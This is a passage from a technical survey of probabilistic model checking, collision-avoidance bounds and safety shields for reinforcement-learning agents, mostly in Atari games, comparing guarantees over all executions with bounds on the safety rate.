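where $P(x,x')$ already includes the agent's choice of action. Katoen (2007), in *Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic*, gives the equivalent rule for the probability of reaching a set of states within $h$ steps.

For example, an agent stops firing when two more frames of "fire" would overheat its gun. The model needs four states: two frames from overheating, one frame from overheating, out of danger, and overheated. With one frame left, the agent is safe with probability 0.75. With two left, it is safe if the no-op goes through immediately or after one repeat:

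$$0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.9375$$

The number of patterns of repeats doubles with every frame, but the number of states stays at four, and all patterns that lead to the same state share the rest of the calculation. Over 18,000 frames, a program would update four numbers 18,000 times instead of adding up $2^{18000}$ terms. Katoen notes that, in general, the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of steps and polynomially with the size of the model.

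*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) applies the method to trained networks that sample their actions. The program starts in the initial state and gets the probability of each action from the network. It adds every state those actions can reach, then repeats the process from the new states. If the network chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, that route contributes $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ to the probability of that transition. When no new states appear, the model checker Storm computes the probability of the event. The network can be any size because the program only needs its outputs.

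The experiments covered three small games, two of them simplified versions of Atari games. The table compares the agent's results when it samples its actions and when it always takes the most probable one.

| Game | Event | Probability, most probable action | Probability, sampled actions | States, sampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (simplified) | crossing without being hit | 0.7 | 0.7 | 496 |
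| Avoidance | collision within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 15,625 |
| Crazy Climber (simplified) | collision at any time | 0.0 | 1.0 | 40,960 |

In Crazy Climber, the same network never collides under one way of choosing actions and is certain to collide eventually under the other. This certainty doesn't show how soon the collision comes, because with no time limit, even a small recurring risk adds up to a probability of one. Under the second way of choosing actions, the safety rate over five minutes could be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

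For Freeway, Gross and Spieker also checked the model without the agent, which gives a bound over all possible ways of playing. The bound on crossing safely was 1.0, so the simplified game seems to allow a player to cross safely every time. The agent's 30% failure rate is therefore probably due to how it plays.

### Bounding the rate when the states are continuous

A program can't list every state if the inputs are continuous quantities such as height and speed. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead computes an upper bound on the probability of failure. The networks it studies advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

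The method divides the inputs into small cells. For each cell $c$, a verification tool finds the set $A_c$ of all advice that the network might give somewhere in the cell. The bound $q(c)$ then assumes the worst advice in that set:

$$q(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_{c'} T(c' \mid c, a)\, q(c')$$

Here $T(c' \mid c, a)$ is the probability of moving to cell $c'$ after advice $a$, and $q$ is 1 for cells that contain a failure. If an outcome could land in several cells, the method assigns its whole probability to the most dangerous one. These assumptions can make the result too high but never too low.

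A high bound can therefore come from coarse cells rather than from a dangerous network. In a simplified version of the problem, Katz and colleagues obtained a useless bound of 1.0 with about 340,000 cells. For the same network, the bound fell to 0.372 with 2.3 million cells and to 0.0305 with 8.9 million. For the full problem, the bound was 0.0605 after about ten days of computing on nine processor cores.

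This bound holds for every starting situation in the model that is 40 seconds from a loss of horizontal separation, but it is probabilistic about what happens next. It also depends on the accuracy of the model of how aircraft move, which assumes, for example, that a pilot who has received climb or descend advice accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

Katz and colleagues chose a probability because a universal analysis classifies a system as unsafe if any sequence of accelerations, however unlikely, leads to a collision. Earlier researchers had proved that no collision could occur, but only under strong assumptions about how the aircraft might move. Relaxing those assumptions would probably have allowed an improbable sequence that ended in a collision, just as sticky actions allow a run in which none of the agent's choices take effect.

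### Why these methods stop at the emulator

Neither method works on the original Atari games, because both need a list of states and transitions. An emulator can save and restore a game's complete state, but it doesn't provide that list. The 128 bytes of memory have $2^{1024}$ possible values, or about $10^{308}$, before counting registers and timers. A game reaches only a small fraction of them, but nobody has a compact description of which ones, because the rules are machine code that the emulator runs. Goodall and Belardinelli judge exact checking "much too big for Atari games" and sample instead.

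A program like Gross and Spieker's could in principle use the emulator to discover the states one by one. With sticky actions and a frame skip of 4, each decision leads to as many as five new states. After ten decisions, or two thirds of a second, there could be 9.8 million states. The method is practical only if different patterns of repeated actions soon lead to the same state, and differences in timers, scores and enemy positions can prevent this.

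The agent's view of the game makes this worse. Gross and Spieker require a policy that depends only on the model's current state, but an Atari agent chooses its action from the last few screens. Each state would have to include those screens and the last action executed. Treating the whole history as the state is enough for following 30 separate runs, but different histories would then never lead to the same state. The model would have at least as many states as there are executions, and model checking would lose the efficiency it gains when executions share states.

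The bounds of Katz and colleagues are hard to apply to Atari agents for different reasons. Their networks each take four continuous numbers as input, while a typical Atari agent takes four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Cutting the range of each number in half would create $2^{28224}$ cells, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not scale well to images. The method also needs a description of how the world moves from one cell to the next, which the emulator doesn't supply.

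Researchers can avoid these problems by writing a simpler game, as Gross and Spieker did for Freeway. Their version keeps the chicken in the middle column and has fewer pixels. The 70% is exact for that version but does not bound the agent's safety in the original game.

### What each claim is good for

A guarantee over all executions holds regardless of how often each one occurs. Chatterjee and colleagues argue similarly for checking whether a property holds with probability one, because the answer is less sensitive to errors in a model's probabilities. They also point out that any lower threshold needs a justification. A developer who requires a rate of 99% has to explain why one failure in a hundred is acceptable, which is generally not easy.

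A guarantee can also be lost if one extra start or a longer time limit adds an unsafe execution, and it can't rank agents that all fail it. Suppose an operator plans to run 10,000 games under sticky actions and must choose between agents with safety rates of 95% and 99.9%. Neither has a universal guarantee, but the operator should expect about 500 violations from the first and 10 from the second. If each violation costs \$100, the safer agent is worth up to \$49,000 more. This calculation becomes less reliable the more actual use differs from the noise model.

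A proof that covers only some executions can also give a lower bound on the safety rate. Suppose a developer proves that an agent is safe in every execution with no more than ten repeats in a row. A violation then requires a streak of at least eleven, which occurs in about 0.3% of five-minute runs at a stickiness of 0.25. The safety rate must therefore be at least about 99.7%, even without sampling any runs. If the stickiness rises to 0.5, the proof still holds, but nearly every run contains such a streak, so the proof no longer gives a useful lower bound.

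Another combination, which has the same form as the aircraft result, is that for each of the 30 no-op starts, at least 95% of runs with sticky actions are safe. This claim needs no assumption about how often each start occurs. If a tester plays 125 runs from each start, or 3,750 in total, and all of them are safe, this supports the claim with 95% confidence.

A guarantee over all executions can conflict with a requirement that must hold with probability one. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies players who must reach a modest average payoff in every execution and a higher one with probability one. In one of its examples, a player can meet either requirement alone but not both. While guaranteeing the modest payoff, the player can bring the probability of the higher payoff as close to one as desired, but never to exactly one.

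In Atari games, a guarantee for one property could considerably lower the safety rate for another. To guarantee that it never overheats its gun under sticky actions, an agent in Assault must practically stop firing, which leaves it with almost no way to destroy the enemies that can take one of its lives.

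## Whether looking ahead during play can remove the remaining violations

In Assault, blocking a single shot can be enough to keep the gun from overheating. A shield is a program that checks each of the agent's actions before the game executes it, and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state. The agent needs no further training. Since ALE can save and restore a game, a shield can test where an action leads before the agent takes it.

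### The bounded-prescience shield

Giacobbe and colleagues built a shield from the same parts as their safety analysis, the emulator and the labelling functions. They call it a bounded-prescience shield because it searches only a fixed number of steps ahead, written $H$. At each decision, it works as follows:

1. Save the game and simulate the agent's own play for $H$ steps. If no unsafe state appears, restore the game and execute the agent's action.
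2. If an unsafe state does appear, roll the game back and try other sequences of actions, looking for one that stays safe for $H$ steps.
3. Execute the first action of a safe sequence. If several first actions qualify, take the one that the agent's network ranks highest.
4. If every sequence reaches an unsafe state within $H$ steps, execute the agent's original choice.

Giving control back to the agent in step 4 doesn't make the run any less safe, because by then a violation is certain whatever the agent does.

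With $n$ actions and a look-ahead of $H$ steps, the search may have to try $n^H$ sequences. For 18 actions and five steps, that is about 1.9 million at a single decision, and a five-minute game has 4,500 decisions at four frames each. The shield usually does far less work, because the agent's own path is safe most of the time and checking it takes only five simulated steps. The shield also keeps a record of unsafe paths from one decision to the next. But each additional step of look-ahead multiplies the number of sequences in the worst case by 18.

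### What the shield repaired

Giacobbe and colleagues tested DQN and IQN with a shield that looked five steps ahead, using the same 30 no-op starts as before. Both agents then satisfied every shallow property, including Assault:overheat, in all 30 runs. Three steps of look-ahead were enough for the properties the researchers considered simple. The shield also removed the remaining violations of some harder properties that an agent had already satisfied in most of its runs.

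The shield did nothing for many other properties. DQN still had no safe run on 26 properties, and IQN still had none on 21. The extended abstract counts properties by how many of six agents satisfy them. The shield raised the number that all six satisfied from four to nine, but the number that none satisfied fell only from 24 to 22. The full paper's conclusion that the shield improves the safety of all agents "across all games" is therefore too strong.

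This pattern makes sense if the shield mainly corrects late mistakes. An agent that fires one shot too many needs a different action only at the last moment, but one that loses a life in every run may get into trouble long before the shield can detect it. Looking five steps ahead covers only a third of a second at four frames per step.

### Five safe steps and a safe run

The shield guarantees what Giacobbe and colleagues call bounded safety, which means that whenever a safe path of $H$ steps exists, the agent's next action starts one. That path can still lead to a state where a violation is unavoidable. In Bowling, for example, a wide throw violates Bowling:no-hit hundreds of frames later. At the moment of the throw, every five-step path is safe, so the shield allows it. When the ball is five steps from missing, no safe path is left. Searching even 50 decisions ahead would require checking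 up to about $10^{63}$ sequences.

We can state exactly when a limited search is enough. Let $D_k$ be the set of states from which some sequence of actions stays safe for $k$ more steps, and $D_\infty$ the set from which some sequence stays safe until the end of the game. From a state in $D_H$, the shield takes the first step of a safe path. The remaining $H-1$ steps of that path show that the new state is in $D_{H-1}$, but it may not be in $D_H$. In a deterministic game, the shield therefore keeps the whole run safe if the run starts in $D_\infty$ and

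$$D_{H-1} = D_\infty$$

Under this condition, an agent that can survive $H-1$ more steps can also survive to the end, so the next search will succeed too.

Shallow properties meet the condition with a short search. By definition, a safe strategy still existed at most 10 frames before any violation, so an agent that can stay safe for 10 frames can stay safe for the rest of the game. If the agent acts on every frame, an 11-frame shield guarantees the property in every execution from every start that allows a safe run, and we can know this without playing the runs. For Assault:overheat, an even shorter search should be enough, because not firing is always safe. The guarantee depends on the property being shallow, which Giacobbe and colleagues judged from their knowledge of the games.

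The full paper describes the shield's rule in two incompatible ways. In the introduction, the shield chooses an action whose continuations are all safe, but the formal definition and the algorithm description require only one safe continuation. Requiring only one is right for a deterministic game. Suppose the gun in Assault is two shots from overheating and the agent chooses no-op. Some continuations are unsafe because the agent could then fire repeatedly, but the shield can block those shots later. Under the introduction's rule, the shield would have to reject the no-op and every other action.

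### Looking ahead when actions may stick

Finding one safe continuation is not enough under sticky actions, because the emulator may repeat the previous action instead of executing the chosen one. Suppose the emulator has just executed "fire", and one more frame of it would overheat the gun. The agent chooses no-op. If the simulation does not repeat "fire", the shield finds a safe path and approves the no-op. In the real game, the emulator repeats "fire" one time in four, and the gun overheats. No other action would have been safer by then. The shield's mistake was to approve the previous shot because it had found one continuation that happened to be safe.

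If the saved copy of the game includes the random number generator's state, the shield could time its actions to avoid every unlucky streak within its lookahead range. The measured safety rate would then be much too high for any setting where the noise is unpredictable.

A better rule for noisy games would approve an action only if the agent could stay safe for $H$ steps whatever the draws turn out to be. This costs more, since each frame now has 18 possible actions and two possible draws, or up to 60 million combinations over five frames. It also leaves some risk. Suppose the rule lets the agent fire only when the gun could overheat after no fewer than five unwanted repeats in a row. If a game has 100 moments when the agent stops firing with only that margin, the safety rate is

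$$(1 - 0.25^5)^{100} \approx 0.91$$

With a margin of ten repeats, it is 99.99%. Looking further ahead makes violations rarer very quickly, but no finite look-ahead rules them out while the agent keeps firing.

Random frame skips have a maximum length, so a shield that checks every possible length can guarantee a shallow property in every execution. Giacobbe and colleagues tested their shield only with no-op starts, so their results don't show how it performs under either kind of noise.

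### Looking ahead in a learned model

A shield that searches in the emulator is too slow for most training, and outside games an exact simulator is usually unavailable. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore used the learned model of DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. At each decision, their shield samples 512 possible 15-step futures from this model, assuming the agent keeps following its usual policy. A separate network, called a safety critic, estimates the violations expected after those 15 steps, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps, or two seconds.

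The next 30 steps must be safe with a probability of at least 90%. A margin of nine percentage points for sampling error raises the threshold to 99%, so the agent keeps control only if at least 507 of the 512 futures appear safe. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to avoid violations chooses the action.

This shield can account for noise because the futures it samples include unlucky ones. But it applies the 90% requirement only to what would happen if the usual policy continued. When that policy fails the test, the shield switches to a backup network without testing whether that network is any safer.

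The safety critic can also miss a large risk that is less than certain, because it predicts an expected cost while the test treats each future as simply safe or unsafe. If a violation costs $C$, a future counts as unsafe only when its total cost reaches about $0.97C$. If all 512 futures ended in states with a 50% chance of a violation soon afterwards, an accurate critic would add about $0.5C$ to each, and all 512 would count as safe. The critic can still detect a nearly certain trap, such as a conveyor belt that carries a robot into acid.

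In their original study, Goodall and Belardinelli trained one agent per game for 40 million frames with the shield and one without it. Violations during training fell from 11,726 to 8,579 in Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest. The best score rose in Assault and fell in Seaquest. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Theory and Applications of Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, give results for five games with the newer DreamerV3:

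| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Change | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | −33% | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | −92% | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | −21% | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | −97% | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | −45% | 4,860 | 145,550 |

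Violations fell in all five games, so the shield probably helps, although each game had only one training run. The choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the shield. In Enduro, IQN and Rainbow had fewer violations without a shield (129,012 and 108,000) than DreamerV3 had with one.

The remaining violations were frequent. Even in KungFuMaster, where the shield helped most, the agent averaged one violation per minute of play. This average covers all of training, so it doesn't give the finished agent's safety rate.

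Nor does the 90% requirement promise a high safety rate over a whole game. A five-minute game contains 150 stretches of 30 steps. If each is safe with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the whole game is safe with probability

$$0.9^{150} \approx 0.0000001$$

For a 95% safety rate over five minutes, the risk in each stretch would have to be about 0.03% instead of 10%.

### Why the bound needs an accurate model

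The error bound in the original study covers sampling error but not errors in the learned model. If the 512 futures were sampled from the real game, the chance of overestimating safety by nine percentage points or more would be below 0.1%. But if the model predicts that a gun will cool faster than it really does, sampling more futures makes the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

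In a follow-up paper, Goodall and Belardinelli extend the bound to learned models. They measure the model's error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the real and predicted probabilities of any event. For an estimate with error $\epsilon$ over $n$ steps, the one-step error must satisfy

$$D_{TV} \le \frac{\epsilon}{n}$$

in every state. The bound then needs four times as many samples as it does for the real game. With an error of nine percentage points over 30 steps, the model's one-step predictions could be off by at most 0.3 percentage points. Small errors matter because they add up along the simulated future.

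It is very hard to show that a model is this accurate. The paper also calculates how many times an agent could try each action in a state to be sure of having enough data to learn the probabilities by counting outcomes. For a game with only 1,000 states and 18 actions, the formula gives about 1.5 trillion tries per action at 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the figure suggests how far the theory is from being practical for Atari.

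The slides give a more practical argument. Dreamer's training reduces a measure of prediction error, and the error about the game's real states can't exceed the error about the model's own summary of what the agent has seen. This is a good reason to use such a model, but it does not establish the bound, because the theorem requires a small error in every state. Training reduces the average error on states the agent has visited, and the model has the least data on rare dangerous states.

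### Limiting the risk over a whole run

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to limit the probability of a violation over the whole run instead of the next few steps, partly because short look-ahead can favour dangerous routes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in a simulated crossroads, the agent preferred a more rewarding but less safe route whenever the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead.

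Many shields for random environments compare the risk of each action with a fixed limit. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out that such shields do not guarantee an overall probability of staying safe, because an agent can repeatedly take risks that are each within the limit.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by giving the agent a risk budget for the whole run. They first compute $\beta(s)$, an upper estimate of the lowest possible probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state $s$. The agent starts with a budget equal to the permitted risk, say 1%. With each action $a$, it also chooses a budget $q(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might come next, subject to two rules:

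$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,q(s') \le q(s), \qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

Suppose that after the agent chooses no-op, the gun cools with probability 0.75 and gets hotter with probability 0.25. The agent could assign a budget of 0.2% to the cooler state and 3.4% to the hotter one, since the probability-weighted average is exactly 1%. Each budget must also be at least as large as the lowest possible risk in its state.

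An unsafe state has a $\beta$ of 1, so the agent can enter one only with a budget of 100%. A budget that starts at 1% and never rises on average can reach 100% in at most 1% of runs. The rules therefore limit the risk for the whole run, whatever its length, both during and after training.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on a media-streaming task, several small grids and a version of Pacman with one ghost. The shielded agent stayed within its safety limit throughout training in every environment. The safety model for Pacman had more than 100,000 states even without the coins, which the researchers left out because coins don't affect whether the ghost catches the player.

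The method needs a list of the states relevant to safety and the probability of each transition between them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes software that generates such a list from the code of a grid game with a single command. With risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents still had a few violations, as expected when the threshold is above zero.

### Why a probability is harder to enforce than a ban

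If the model is correct and the run starts in a state from which permanent safety is possible, a shield that allows no risk prevents every violation and never interferes with an agent that is already safe in every execution. Heck and colleagues prove that for any permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both.

For example, suppose a game of Assault starts after either 0 or 1 no-ops, with equal probability, and the agent is allowed to overheat its gun in at most half of its runs. An agent that overheats it after only one of the two starts complies, but an agent that overheats it after both does not. In a run that starts after 0 no-ops, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done after 1 when it decides whether to block the shot that would overheat the gun. If it blocks the shot, it may interfere with an agent that complies.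 If it allows the shot, and for the same reason allows such a shot after 1 no-op, an agent that overheats its gun after both starts will do so in every run.

A safe shield therefore has to block some acceptable agents. Heck and colleagues block fewer of them by building up a list of permitted choices. Their shield first allows only the safest actions. When it observes a new choice, it calculates the highest risk any agent could reach using everything on the list, and adds the choice only if that risk stays within the limit. In the online version, the list changes only between runs. Heck and colleagues prove that changing it during a run can allow unsafe agents, even if every version of the list is safe by itself.

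In Assault with sticky actions, a shield that allowed no risk would have to block nearly every shot. Allowing a small risk would let the agent play, but the shield would then have to handle the problem that Heck and colleagues describe.

### Doing without an exact model

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a range for each uncertain transition probability and guarantees that the risk stays within the limit even for the worst values in those ranges. If the ranges come from samples, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. This is useful for robots or traffic, but it would not solve the main problem on the Atari, which is the lack of a usable list of the game's states. Researchers already know the probability that an action sticks.

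*ProSh* (2025) needs no model. It also gives the agent a risk budget, and a learned critic estimates the lowest achievable risk. Its theory covers deterministic environments, which would suit Atari games with no-op starts. However, the guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and a network trained on the agent's own experience may be wrong about dangerous states the agent has rarely visited. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) also trains a critic, which estimates whether a whole sequence of actions, called an option, will finish safely. In simulated city navigation, this made training considerably safer than one-step shielding did, without reducing task performance. A run can contain many options, so the total risk can be large even if the risk of each option is acceptable.

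### What a guarantee would take in Assault

A shield can guarantee safety in every execution if the simulation matches the real game exactly, the labelling function is correct, and the search is long enough to detect every trap in time. With no-op starts and no noise during play, Assault:overheat meets these conditions as long as the emulator restores its state exactly. With the shield, an agent that previously overheated its gun in one run out of ten would never do so, even from untested starts.

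With sticky actions, an agent that fires regularly can't have this guarantee, but a shield could still limit its risk over a whole game. If the gun's heat depends only on the player's shots, the shield could use a model of just the heat level, the firing mechanism and the last executed action, rather than all of Assault, just as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could ignore the coins in Pacman. It could make the agent stop firing once ten unwanted repeats in a row would overheat the gun. Even if the agent stopped at this point 2,000 times per game, the gun would overheat in only about 0.2% of games.

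The researcher would have to work out the heating rule from the game's code or from experiments, and a mistake in the rule would invalidate the limit. For "don't lose a life", the model would also have to include the positions and movements of the enemies and their shots, which make up most of the game.
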